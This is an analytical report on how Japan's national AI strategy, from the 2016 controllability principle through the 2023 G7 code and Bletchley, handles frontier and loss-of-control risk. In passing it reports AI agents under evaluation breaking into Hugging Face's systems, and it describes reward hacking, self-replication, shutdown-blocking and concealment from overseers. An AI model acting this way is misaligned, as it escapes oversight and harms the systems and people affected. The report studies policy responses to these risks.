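# Frontier and catastrophic AI risk in Japan's national AI strategy

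## What counts as frontier and catastrophic risk, and how to read a Japanese strategy document

Japan's national AI strategy consists of the laws, Cabinet plans, guidelines and international agreements with which the government steers the development and use of AI. Its legal basis is the AI Promotion Act of 2025, and its current core is *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Government of Japan, 2026), which the Cabinet adopted on 14 July 2026. The strategy's purpose is mainly economic. The plan presents AI as a remedy for population decline, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages, and aims to make Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world.

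The same documents also cover dangers of AI ranging from a recording that imitates a singer's voice without permission to a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Officials call all of these "risk". To judge how much attention the strategy gives to the gravest dangers, a reader needs definitions and a way to tell a commitment from a passing mention.

### Frontier AI, catastrophe and extinction

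Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike software that does one job, a general-purpose model can write prose, find bugs in code and operate a computer. A model that counted as frontier last year may not count now. The second Basic Plan uses the phrase "highly capable frontier AI". It has footnotes for "multimodal" and "open-source" but none for this phrase, so readers have to guess which models it covers.

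Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale from misuse, accident or AI systems that escape human control. Existential risk is the extreme case, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered pandemic that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential. A government can prepare for catastrophes without holding any view on existential risk.

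### Loss of control

Those two terms describe the size of a harm, while loss of control describes a way for harm to come about. The reference definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review that governments requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

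They set three conditions. The systems need capabilities that could undermine control, such as hiding their behaviour from overseers, carrying out long plans alone and blocking a shutdown. The systems also need a propensity to use those capabilities that way. And people must deploy them somewhere with enough access and permissions to do damage. An agent with a cloud platform account has more opportunity to do so than a customer-service chatbot.

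The second condition is the least intuitive. Someone could instruct a system to escape control, but the more common worry is misalignment, in which training leaves a system with goals that its developers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe a harmless example in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

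Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some think it implausible, and others give credence to outcomes as severe as human extinction. The 2026 edition judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. It also excluded what it calls passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they no longer exercise control themselves. The second Basic Plan has a good deal on excessive dependence on AI and on preserving "human agency", and a hurried reader could mistake those passages for a discussion of the kind of loss of control that the 2026 edition assesses.

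Events in 2026 gave reason to question the February judgement. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A scientific panel of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly examined the case. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system. The panel defines loss of control more broadly, as a situation in which people can no longer count on being able to steer an autonomous AI system, hold it within limits or shut it down. Control need not be nearly impossible to regain, so a short episode could qualify. The panel did not predict severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

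*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) still describes current capabilities as insufficient for a loss of control, but it cites the *International AI Safety Report* for this, so it adds little independent support. All three definitions describe AI systems that act outside human direction and that people cannot easily correct or stop. A Japanese document that does not meet even the UN panel's loose definition leaves the subject out.

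Japan plays a small part in this science. It nominated Hiroaki Kitano, chief technology officer of Sony Group, to the *International AI Safety Report*'s advisory panel, according to the UK government's membership notice of July 2025. Panel members give technical feedback and do not endorse policy, so the nomination does not commit the Japanese government to anything. None of the 2026 edition's listed writers and senior advisers has a Japanese affiliation. Its 18 industry reviewers include two South Korean companies, Naver and LG AI Research, but no Japanese company. Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo is Japan's member of the UN panel, and his Matsuo-Iwasawa Laboratory supervised a Japanese translation of that panel's preliminary report.

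### Three groups of risk

Japanese policy texts often run together dangers that have little in common beyond the technology. Three groups are worth keeping apart.

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. The cases that matter most here are cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which officials abbreviate to CBRN, or CBRNE when they include explosives. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

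Loss of control needs no villain, since the system itself acts against its operators' intentions.

Social harm covers misinformation, copyright, privacy and jobs. These harms can be serious, and many are already happening, but they mostly build up case by case, and courts, regulators and employers can respond as they go. Social harm overlaps with misuse. Faking a politician's speech is deliberate, for example, and Bengio and colleagues class manipulation as malicious use. They class labour-market effects as systemic risk, and they dropped privacy and copyright from the 2026 edition to concentrate on frontier risks.

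This report separates the three groups of risk because a measure against one can do nothing about another. Watermarks on generated images, for example, don't reduce the danger from a model that can design a pathogen, and testing a model for signs of deception doesn't help an illustrator whose work was used to train it. When a document lists measures against "risks" in general, readers can mistake a measure against one group for an answer to all three.

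In one paragraph of its first chapter, the second Basic Plan covers portrait rights, voice recordings, copyright, emotional dependence, employment, and agents that find and exploit software vulnerabilities on their own. The plan divides risks into technical risks (large-scale failures from chains of malfunctions), social risks (unclear responsibility, effects on employment) and national security risks (autonomous cyberattacks). It has no separate category for loss of control. The Hugging Face break-in would count as a malfunction under the first category and a cyberattack under the third, but neither would cover the feature that alarmed the UN panel, a system that adopts a goal nobody gave it.

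### Who writes the documents, and how much each one weighs

The AI Strategic Headquarters is the top body, headed by the prime minister and including every Cabinet minister. Its secretariat is an office within the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications write the main guidance for companies. The Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), which ten ministries and five public organisations set up in February 2024, writes technical guides. The texts these bodies produce differ greatly in weight, and the table lists them from strongest to weakest in domestic force.

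| Kind of document | Who issues it | Example | What force it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The Diet, Japan's parliament | AI Promotion Act (2025) | Can create duties and penalties for anyone |
| Cabinet decision | The Cabinet | The two AI Basic Plans | Commits ministries to act; has no direct hold on companies |
| Headquarters guideline | AI Strategic Headquarters | Guideline of 19 December 2025 on appropriate AI development and use | Encourages voluntary effort by everyone involved with AI |
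| Ministry guideline | Economy and communications ministries | AI Guidelines for Business | Voluntary |
| Institute guide | Japan AISI | Guides to safety evaluation and to red teaming (testing from an attacker's point of view) | Reference material for companies' own tests |
| Party proposal | A political party | Recommendations to the government | Binds nobody; shows what legislators want next |
| International declaration | Japan with other governments | Texts of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process | A political promise, with no penalty at home |

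A document issued at a senior level is not necessarily binding. The headquarters guideline comes from the prime minister and the whole Cabinet, but compliance is voluntary. Strong wording in international declarations can also mislead. Their language on grave dangers can be stronger than in any domestic text because a government can sign a declaration without providing staff or money for it.

Most entries in the table are soft law, meaning guidelines and voluntary commitments that carry no penalty. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), Japan promotes AI safety mainly through soft law while officials consider whether regulation is necessary.

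### Five questions

The obvious way to measure a strategy's concern for catastrophe is to search for the words and count. It works badly. Five questions, put to each passage, do better:

1. Do the drafters name the risk?
2. Do they describe its mechanism, that is, how the harm would come about?
3. Do they attach a measure to it?
4. Does some body get staff or money for that measure?
5. Does any duty fall on the developers of the AI?

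A hypothetical strategy document might say, "Mindful that advanced AI may one day escape human control, the Government will accelerate the introduction of AI agents in local government offices." A word count would record one mention of loss of control, but the answer is yes to only the first of the five questions. The sentence doesn't explain how a system might escape. Its only measure promotes adoption, which if anything would increase the risk of losing control. It assigns no staff and requires nothing of developers.

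A second invented sentence might read, "Japan AISI will hire forty engineers to test whether new models can conceal their behaviour from overseers, and developers shall submit models for testing before release." A word count for "loss of control" would find nothing in it, but it helps answer all five questions because concealment from overseers is one of the capabilities that loss of control consists of.

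Real clauses fall between these two. In the second Basic Plan, the Government of Japan promises to respond to AI-enabled cyberattacks, fraud and "various forms of terrorism including CBRNE terrorism", with the National Police Agency in the lead. This identifies the risk and a responsible agency, but the only method given is better capability to deal with AI-related cyber incidents, which would not help against a pathogen. Another item, on young people's use of AI, commits seven ministries and agencies to "necessary measures as appropriate" without specifying them. By contrast, the item on strengthening Japan AISI calls for recruiting technical staff and building evaluation environments.

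Counting how often a phrase appears can overstate a document's focus on risk. "Highly capable frontier AI" occurs eleven times in the plan's English version. Six uses concern frontier AI as a tool, mostly for finding vulnerabilities and strengthening cyber defence, and one concerns semiconductors. Only four treat frontier AI as something to evaluate, govern or worry about.

Readers usually have to look elsewhere to answer the fourth question. The plan lists the responsible ministries in brackets after each item but gives no budgets. Its only sums in yen, in a footnote, are projections of investment in areas such as semiconductors and AI robots. Because soft law dominates, the answer to the fifth question will often be no, so staff and money are the best remaining evidence of how seriously officials take a danger.

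### What "AI safety" means in Japanese policy

In Japanese policy, "AI safety" covers much more than the work on catastrophic misuse and loss of control that the term often suggests to AI researchers abroad. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines it as a state in which people maintain safety and fairness to reduce societal risks from AI use, protect privacy, ensure security against vulnerabilities and external attacks, and keep systems transparent. According to a note, societal risks include physical, psychological and economic ones. Mass casualties would fit under "physical", but the definition doesn't distinguish them from harms such as biased hiring or a leak of personal data. The institute notes that the term's scope differs from country to country and can extend to intellectual property.

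The institute's working group for trials with businesses has sub-groups on robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment. All of this work officially counts as AI safety, so funding or engineers assigned to "AI safety" may have gone to it.

The Japanese original of the status report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), and the institute's own name use the English loanword *sēfuti*, whereas the everyday Japanese word for safety is *anzen*. Translators normally write "safety" for both, so an English reader cannot tell which word the original used.

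Other mistakes are easier to catch. In the English title of the AI Promotion Act, the Cabinet's translators use "deployment" of AI, while Japan AISI uses "utilization". Both shorten the title to "AI Act", which can be confused with the European Union's law. The English version of the second Basic Plan is marked provisional and refers readers to the Japanese for accuracy. It does not contain the phrase "loss of control", though it does mention "AI control functions" in an item on disinformation.

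## 2016 to 2022: controllability in early Japanese AI principles

Japanese officials raised human control of AI with other governments ten years before the second Basic Plan. When the G7's information and communications ministers met in Takamatsu in April 2016, Sanae Takaichi proposed that they start international work on principles for AI developers. She was then Japan's communications minister and has been prime minister since October 2025.

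Tsuchiya (2018), a ministry official, wrote in *Towards AI Network Society* that Takaichi proposed a "non-regulatory and non-binding" framework and that the other countries agreed. Newspapers had expected stricter rules. Two weeks before the meeting, The Japan Times (2016) reported that she would present eight principles, including respect for human dignity and privacy. The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) linked the plan to fears that AI programs might run out of control and harm people, and described rules that developers would have to follow.

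The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications handed out a one-page *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, which listed eight principles: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. The third was "Ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans". The ministry used "AI network system" to mean a communications network with AI among its components.

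Takaichi still claims credit for the proposal. In March 2026 a deputy minister read out her message to the Friends Group, the countries that support the Hiroshima AI Process. In the message, *広島 AI プロセス・フレンズグループ第２回対面会合 高市総理メッセージ* (Takaichi, 2026), she traced the G7's 2023 rules on generative AI back to Takamatsu. She described AI as central to her growth strategy and named information security among the risks to minimise. She did not mention controllability, though she addressed loss of control in another statement that year.

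### The failures that the drafters had in mind

After Takamatsu the ministry gave the drafting to an expert group, the Conference toward AI Network Society, which began work in October 2016 with 34 members and four advisers. Its secretariat explained the reasoning behind each principle in a working paper of 13 December, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *「ＡＩ開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けた国際的議論の用に供する素案の作成に関する論点整理* (2016). The paper cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the danger that machines far more intelligent than people could escape human control, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, which lists ways machine-learning systems can go wrong.

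The secretariat explicitly named the risk that AI becomes uncontrollable (制御不能) and listed failures to guard against. One was reward hacking, in which an AI meets its formal goal in a way that defeats its designers' purpose. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points when it sees no dirt might cover its camera. Users or outsiders might also modify a system and break it, or put it to a use nobody had planned for. Many different AIs on one network might interact badly. An earlier expert group had also raised the case of an AI that modifies itself.

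The secretariat proposed that developers check controllability in advance, both formally (verification) and against what people need (validation). Where loss of control was likely, or its likelihood was unknown, they should experiment in a closed space such as a laboratory, with no connection to outside networks, before releasing the system for general use. After release, people or other trustworthy AI systems should supervise it and be able to stop it, disconnect it or repair it. The secretariat also asked whether emergency stops needed technical standards, and raised but did not answer the question of how to supervise an AI that improves itself or builds other AIs.

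Uncertainty alone was enough to trigger the closed tests, which was a cautious standard, but the guidelines were less cautious in scope. To protect academic freedom, the secretariat suggested applying them only once developers connected a system to an outside network, reasoning that sealed research posed relatively little risk to society. That reasoning holds only if the system stays contained. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still under evaluation, when a developer would be relying on containment.

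### Objections inside the committee

Several members doubted that developers could deliver all this. Kuze said that nobody could guarantee transparency or controllability, but that something had to be done. Kurihara, who wanted sandboxes for testing, warned that in swarm-like systems the group may behave very differently from its members, which limits what testing a single agent can establish. Itakura pointed out that an emergency stop could cause accidents without a procedure for handing control back to people.

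The legal scholar Takehiro Ohya made a more basic objection, arguing that neither people nor machines can make decisions by ethical principles fixed in advance and that demanding this of AI would hinder its development. He wanted principles designed to ensure that someone is always responsible for damage.

Koichi Hori, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, urged the group to take every available step to prevent AI from becoming uncontrollable, including building AI systems to control other AI systems. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) Be?*, Hori (2016) wrote that public anxiety deserved a proper answer and that researchers could neither tell people not to worry nor agree to stop work. He hoped for guidelines that manufacturers would profit from following.

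For *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, Wright (2023) interviewed three experts who had sat on the government's drafting committees. One recalled that computer scientists argued people would not be able to control AI in the future, while legal scholars insisted that people must control it. The drafters reached consensus by keeping the text abstract and non-binding. It is odd that the computer scientists' view helped to produce a vaguer text, since the case for firm measures was stronger if they were right.

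### From "ensuring" to "pay attention"

The group published its draft guidelines on 28 July 2017, with collaboration between AI systems as a ninth principle. According to Tsuchiya's summary, developers should "pay attention to the controllability of AI systems", whereas the aim in Takamatsu had been to ensure controllability.

Kozuka (2018), in *Japan's Response to New Technologies*, reports that the commentary under the principle still encouraged developers to verify and validate systems before real-world use, and to consider human supervision and countermeasures such as shutting a system down or cutting it off from the network. But the drafters wrote nothing about enforcement and carefully avoided the question of liability. Kozuka, a law professor, suspects that the guidelines were meant as a safe harbour, since a developer who followed them could at least show that it had no bad motive.

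In December 2016 the secretariat had suggested firmer tools, as recommendations to governments that would accompany the guidelines. Governments could attach the principles to public procurement and research grants. Independent bodies could certify AI systems, and users who relied on a certificate could face less liability. The secretariat also thought it premature to regulate interoperability by law at such an early stage of AI. In the final introduction, which Wright quotes, the drafters extended that restraint to the guidelines as a whole, using a capitalised "NOT" to rule out treating them as a step towards regulation.

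In May 2018, after the Cabinet Office had begun work on its own principles, the Tokyo machine-learning company Preferred Networks submitted an opinion, *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (2018). The company complained that the 2017 definition of AI covered almost any information system, even a Japanese text-input program that reorders its suggested characters according to past choices. It also called general-purpose AI a hypothesis with no visible technical path. A ministry team had illustrated the 2030s with a story about a family and its humanlike household robots, and the company warned that debate based on fiction could distract people from realistic risks.

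The first complaint was fair, because a shutdown principle that applies equally to a text-input program gives little guidance to the developer of a dangerous system. The second was weaker even in 2018, at least against the controllability principle, because reward hacking was already a known problem in ordinary machine learning. The electronics industry association JEITA (2018) was milder, presenting AI as a way to solve social problems and asking for accurate public understanding of it.

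Wright argues that guidelines relevant only to future advanced systems let developers overlook present harms such as gender discrimination. Industry and its critics thus both had reasons to want less discussion of machines escaping control.

### Seven principles, and a society made ready for AI

The Cabinet Office took over the subject in spring 2018. One of Wright's interviewees described a struggle among three ministries over who should "own" AI, with the communications ministry stressing networks to support its claim. The new council received the 2017 guidelines as discussion material, and Kozuka expected it to produce roughly similar rules.

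On 29 March 2019 the council published the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. There are seven:

1. Human-centricity, including protection of fundamental human rights
2. Education and literacy
3. Privacy protection
4. Security
5. Fair competition
6. Fairness, accountability and transparency
7. Innovation

Privacy, security, transparency and accountability carried over from 2017, but controllability and safety did not, at least as headings. Human-centricity is the closest principle to controllability, but its commitment to rights and dignity doesn't require developers to test whether a shutdown works.

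By 2019 the emphasis had moved to Japan's social and economic problems. The Government of Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* opens with population ageing and labour shortages and looks ahead to Society 5.0. The government has used this name since 2016 for a future in which AI and data from the physical world combine to meet everyone's needs. To get there, Japan would become an "AI-Ready Society", which has redesigned its education, industry and governance so that it can use AI effectively and safely. In 2017 developers had been expected to adapt by keeping their systems within human control, but by 2019 most of the adapting was left to society.

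According to Wright, the council also dropped a proposed principle that would have banned military development and use of AI in the spirit of the constitution's renunciation of war. Most members hesitated because the question was politically sensitive and the council wanted a text that both the United States and China could accept.

The communications ministry continued its own series with the AI Utilization Guidelines of 2019. They have ten principles, and the one on proper utilisation includes the possibility of human intervention where appropriate. This keeps some of the idea of controllability, but less than in 2017, because intervening in a particular decision is easier than regaining control of a system that is working against its operators.

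### The strategies of 2019, 2021 and 2022

In June 2019 the government adopted the Social Principles as part of its first AI Strategy. The strategy was based on the view that competition between the United States and China had left Japan behind. Wright lists four objectives: training people for the AI era, leading in the industrial application of AI, building a sustainable society that includes women, older people and foreigners, and leading international networks for research and education. The government would immediately remove institutional obstacles, and companies would comply with the Social Principles through self-regulation. On AI ethics, the strategy mainly called for continued discussion in bodies such as the OECD and the G7.

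The 2021 strategy was a follow-up to this one. The 2022 strategy responded to the Covid-19 pandemic and added an objective on protecting lives and property in imminent crises such as pandemics and large-scale disasters. It treated AI as a way to respond to mass-casualty events, but not as a possible cause of them.

They also labeled the ethics section "ELSI", for ethical, legal and social implications. The approach dates from the Human Genome Project, and Wright argues that in Japan it leaves ethics to be dealt with after the technology exists. Controllability fits that approach badly, because the tests of 2016 had to come before release.

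The table answers the five questions for the 2017 guidelines and the 2019 strategy. The answers for the strategy rely on Wright's account, which focuses on ethics and could have left out a technical clause.

| Question | 2017 draft guidelines | 2019 AI Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Do the drafters name the risk? | Yes, controllability is a separate principle | No, it is not among the seven principles adopted |
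| Do they describe its mechanism? | Yes, mainly in the December 2016 working paper | No |
| Do they attach a measure? | Yes: advance checks, human supervision, shutdown | Only general discussion of AI ethics abroad |
| Does some body get staff or money? | No | Ministries get tasks on talent, industry and research, none on control |
| Does any duty fall on developers? | No, compliance is voluntary | No, companies regulate themselves |

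### Dropped, or folded into general safety?

Officials who say that the early concern survived can cite the working paper. The secretariat had given controllability, security and safety one shared requirement, advance verification and validation, so a later drafter could merge them without changing the text much. The ministry never discarded the 2017 guidelines either. Officials merged them with two other texts into the AI Guidelines for Business in 2024, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024).

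Safety in the 2017 guidelines, however, meant preventing harm to life, body or property "through actuators or other devices", which mainly describes robots and machinery. A program that copied itself across a network to avoid shutdown might not injure anyone. Only the controllability principle clearly covered that case, so drafters who treat the two principles as one lose that coverage.

The interpretation that controllability was folded into safety fits the communications ministry's guidelines, which kept parts of the idea in reduced form. It doesn't fit the Cabinet Office's Social Principles, which had no safety heading. The national strategies adopted the Social Principles, so at that level Japan dropped controllability as a separate principle. This didn't affect any programmes or staff, because the 2017 guidelines hadn't come with any.

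## 2023: generative AI, the Hiroshima AI Process and the Bletchley summit

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Japan's national AI strategy had no heading for human control of AI. Over the next year the government backed three texts on the risks of the new systems: a list that an expert council wrote for it in May 2023, a G7 code of conduct in October, and the Bletchley Park summit declaration in November. The council's list mostly covers leaks, fraud, copyright and jobs. The G7 code also covers weapons of mass destruction and models that copy themselves, and the declaration refers to possible catastrophic harm.

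Japan's domestic list of AI risks consisted almost entirely of everyday harms. The international texts covered grave risks, but that wording came mostly from Washington rather than Japan.

### Seven risks in fifteen days

The government's AI Strategy Council, also translated officially as the AI Strategic Council, had eight outside members. Yutaka Matsuo chaired it, and its members included Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. Its first meeting, on 11 May 2023, lasted 40 minutes. According to the council's minutes, *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told members that AI could improve the economy and society but also carried risks, and that Japan had to deal properly with both. He said that no country had opted purely for promotion or purely for regulation, and that Japan, as chair of the G7, had to lead on common rules.

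The council finished its text fifteen days later. These are the seven risks in the official English outline, the AI Strategic Council's *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*, slightly shortened:

1. Leaks of confidential information and improper use of personal information
2. Crime that is more sophisticated and easier to commit
3. Social instability and confusion due to disinformation
4. More sophisticated cyberattacks
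5. The handling of generative AI in education
6. Copyright infringement
7. Higher unemployment

For most of these, the council advised applying existing law first and, if that fell short, considering new measures in light of what other countries were doing.

Disinformation caused the most alarm. The full Japanese text of the AI Strategic Council's *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023) cites a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon that had just moved share prices. According to the minutes of the council's second meeting, *第2回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), one member called false information and influence operations the largest risk because anyone could now throw society into confusion. Sanae Takaichi, by then minister for science policy and economic security, listed leaks of sensitive technology, personal data, intellectual property, faked video and audio, and dangers to public order and democracy. The minutes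 do not show her raising human control of AI, which she had raised in 2016. Taro Kono, the digital minister, warned that a fixation on risks would make Japan needlessly timid about AI.

The council addressed mass-casualty misuse only indirectly, under the heading of crime. It wrote that people might commit crimes with information from generative AI on how to make weapons, cannabis, stimulants or narcotics. It compared this to harmful search results, but said that an ordinary person could get the information more easily from a chatbot and that deleting it was harder. Officials had put the same worry more bluntly in the issue paper that the Cabinet Office published for the first meeting, writing that an AI might teach someone how to make weapons or commit fraud.

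The council also relied on remedies for ordinary crime, pointing to the criminal code's provisions on fraud, the law on weapons manufacturing and the cannabis law. It wanted software that suppresses improper answers, and research into how to control generative AI and why it behaves as it does. The request for research was the closest the council came to the science of keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions. Its stated aim was to stop people from using AI for fraud and weapon-making, and did not extend to systems that act against their operators.

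### What the council left out

Neither the Japanese text nor the English outline deals with AI systems acting outside human direction. A narrow remit cannot explain the omission, because the council wrote that it had broadly set out the currently conceivable risks to people's lives, freedom, property and rights, to get as accurate a picture of them as possible.

Security policy is a better reason for part of the gap. The council left questions about AI in national security to specialist departments because information had to be controlled, and some of the thinking on biological or nuclear weapons may have been left to them too. That would not explain the gap on loss of control, which is as much a technical failure as a security matter.

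The idea was already known. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that outside testers had checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own. The same month the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The council listed the letter in the last row of an annex on debates abroad, after entries on Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT and China's draft rules. It reported that well-known AI researchers had signed the letter but gave no opinion on it. The English outline has no annex, so its readers would not learn that the council knew of the letter.

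At the council's first meeting, a member reported that some participants in a recent World Economic Forum event wanted generative AI to pass a safety check before release, similar to drug approval, but the council's final text only suggested that officials look at third-party certification and audits. Another member predicted that models would soon handle longer and larger tasks, an ability that AI agents now depend on. The minutes record this as a point about technical progress and competition and do not link it to any danger.

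By contrast, the council gave economic decline its own paragraph, describing the risk of *not* using generative AI as "of a different character" from the rest. It warned that if Japan took no part in development, it might fail to understand the technology's risks. Japan's digital services deficit, which the council put at four trillion yen, could grow, foreign suppliers could cut the country off, and its productivity could fall behind. The council also counted Doraemon and Astro Boy, the friendly robots of Japanese comics, as an intangible national asset.

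The council did ask the government to keep identifying risks that might arise later, with expert help, and to prepare for unexpected events. Loss of control could have been added this way, but in the short run officials worked on the risks already on the list. Science Japan reported that the government's AI Strategy Team took up copyright within days. According to Digital Watch's *Japan’s draft Integrated Innovation Strategy 2023*, the risks named in that draft included copyright infringement and leaks of confidential information. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which had written the controllability principle of 2017, later put all seven risks on a slide whose heading described them as problems that existing principles could not fully handle.

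### How the G7 code got its list of grave risks

The G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit that May, with an initial agenda that resembled the council's. Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) described a working group on issues "from copyright to disinformation". Officials had set its first meeting for 30 May. That day the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

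The working group began by surveying member governments, and the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) reports their answers. In their statement of 7 September, the G7 digital ministers (2023) listed shared concerns including transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, security and safety. They also published ten draft principles for developers, none of which mentions weapons or self-replication.

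The G7's ten principles are much like the eight voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), released seven weeks earlier. Each commitment has a counterpart among the principles. The two new principles concern risk-management plans and technical standards.

The final version, which the G7 leaders endorsed on 30 October, added the grave risks. It consists of eleven guiding principles and eleven matching actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Under the first action, developers should test their systems inside and outside the company, before and after release, and reduce the risks they find. They should pay attention to seven kinds of risk, five of which follow the American list of what testers should look for, often nearly word for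 word.

| Risk in the G7 code | In the White House testing list of July 2023? | What the G7 added |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes, except nuclear | Nuclear risks; mention of non-state actors |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Yes, almost identical | The word "offensive" |
| Health and safety, including tool use and control of physical systems | Yes, in part | Health; interference with critical infrastructure |
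| Models that copy themselves or train other models | Yes, copying only | Training other models |
| Societal risks such as bias and discrimination | Yes | Breaches of law, including on privacy |
| Threats to democratic values and human rights | No | The whole item, including disinformation |
| A chain reaction from a single event | No | The whole item |

**Weapons.** The G7 said advanced AI could lower the barriers to developing, acquiring or using such weapons, so that a group without the usual expertise might succeed. This is a much graver risk than the one in the council's sentence on weapons and narcotics, although both involve a model answering a question it should refuse.

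A model that can find and exploit software weaknesses in a cyberattack can also help defenders repair them. The drafters kept the American caveat that developers might reasonably leave this capability in their models.

Under tool use, the code covers systems that interact with other systems, operate machinery or interfere with power, water or transport. It does not specify whether a person directs the system or the system acts on its own.

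**Self-replication and training other models.** A program that has copied itself to other machines is harder to shut down, because the operator has to find every copy. A model that trains another could produce a successor that nobody has tested. The G7 drafters explained neither mechanism. In 2016, Japanese officials had raised the problem of AI that builds other AI, but researchers in many countries shared this worry, so it does not show that Japan proposed the addition.

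Among social harms, the American list included bias, discrimination and privacy. The G7 made democracy and human rights a separate item that included disinformation, which brings its code close to the Japanese council's third risk.

A chain reaction from one event could harm a whole city, field of activity or community. These are the largest harms on the list, but they fall well short of extinction.

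Only the self-replication item directly concerns loss of control, and it covers a model's ability to replicate itself but not its tendency to do so. The eleven actions include testing in secure environments before release but omit the human supervision and emergency stops that Japanese officials had discussed in 2016.

The G7 governments asked developers to look out for AI's ability to copy itself, "as appropriate", and gave no opinion on where it might lead. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* goes too far in treating this item, together with the one on weapons, as a tacit endorsement of the view that AI may threaten humanity as nuclear war does.

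### Who pressed for which items

The overlap in wording is the best evidence, and it points to the United States. *U.S. Leads Global Efforts in AI Governance and Trust*, which appears to be a US government text reposted by a website, also credits the United States with having "internationalized and expanded on" its voluntary commitments through the Hiroshima process. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, by Inflection AI, one of the companies that made the July commitments, agrees that the code builds on them. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, find more generally that the code builds on policies that G7 members already had.

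In a July 2023 announcement reposted by News Photos Features, the White House named Japan among 20 governments it had consulted on the American commitments. It wanted the commitments to "support and complement" Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima process. Japanese officials therefore probably knew the testing list three months before it became G7 policy in talks that they chaired.

The published texts do not show which governments proposed the additions on nuclear risks, training other models, critical infrastructure, democracy and chain reactions. Japan could have proposed any of them, but outside reports of its priorities give no sign that it did. According to Access Partnership's *Japan’s plan for the G7 AI Hiroshima Process* (2023), Japan planned for the draft code to cover basic corporate responsibilities, disclosure and content management. Asia News Network's *G7 reaches basic agreement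 on generative AI development guidelines*, on the October talks in Kyoto, emphasized the identification of risks, personal data, copyright and disinformation. The final code's eleventh action, on personal data and intellectual property, was not a separate item in the September principles. It fits Japan's interests, but several other members had the same concerns.

The G7 governments call the code voluntary guidance and leave each country to apply it in its own way. Its strongest provision is that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, which the G7 calls "not acceptable", but no government undertook to enforce it. This mattered less for the European Union, which was already writing a law. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023)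 presents the code as a complement to the binding rules of the EU AI Act. Japan had no such law, so the code contained the only request that Japanese developers test for these dangers.

### The framework of December

The G7's digital ministers completed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework on 1 December, and the leaders endorsed it on 6 December. The Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024) calls it the world's first international effort to promote safe, secure and trustworthy advanced AI. The framework consists of the OECD report, guiding principles for everyone involved with AI, the code of conduct for developers, and joint projects.

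The communications ministry's slides for its study group on AI governance, *国際動向報告（広島AIプロセス等）* (2025), give research to counter disinformation as the only example of the joint projects. In September 2023 the ministers had given a similar example, distinguishing AI-generated falsehoods from genuine material. The governments' own cooperation therefore began with disinformation, the danger that had worried the Japanese council most, while CBRN and self-replication entered the framework as risks for companies to test for.

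### The Bletchley Declaration

Two days after the G7 leaders published the code, 28 countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at the AI Safety Summit in Britain. Japan, the United States and China were among them. The declaration concerns "frontier AI", which covers the most capable general-purpose models and some specialised systems that could cause comparable harm.

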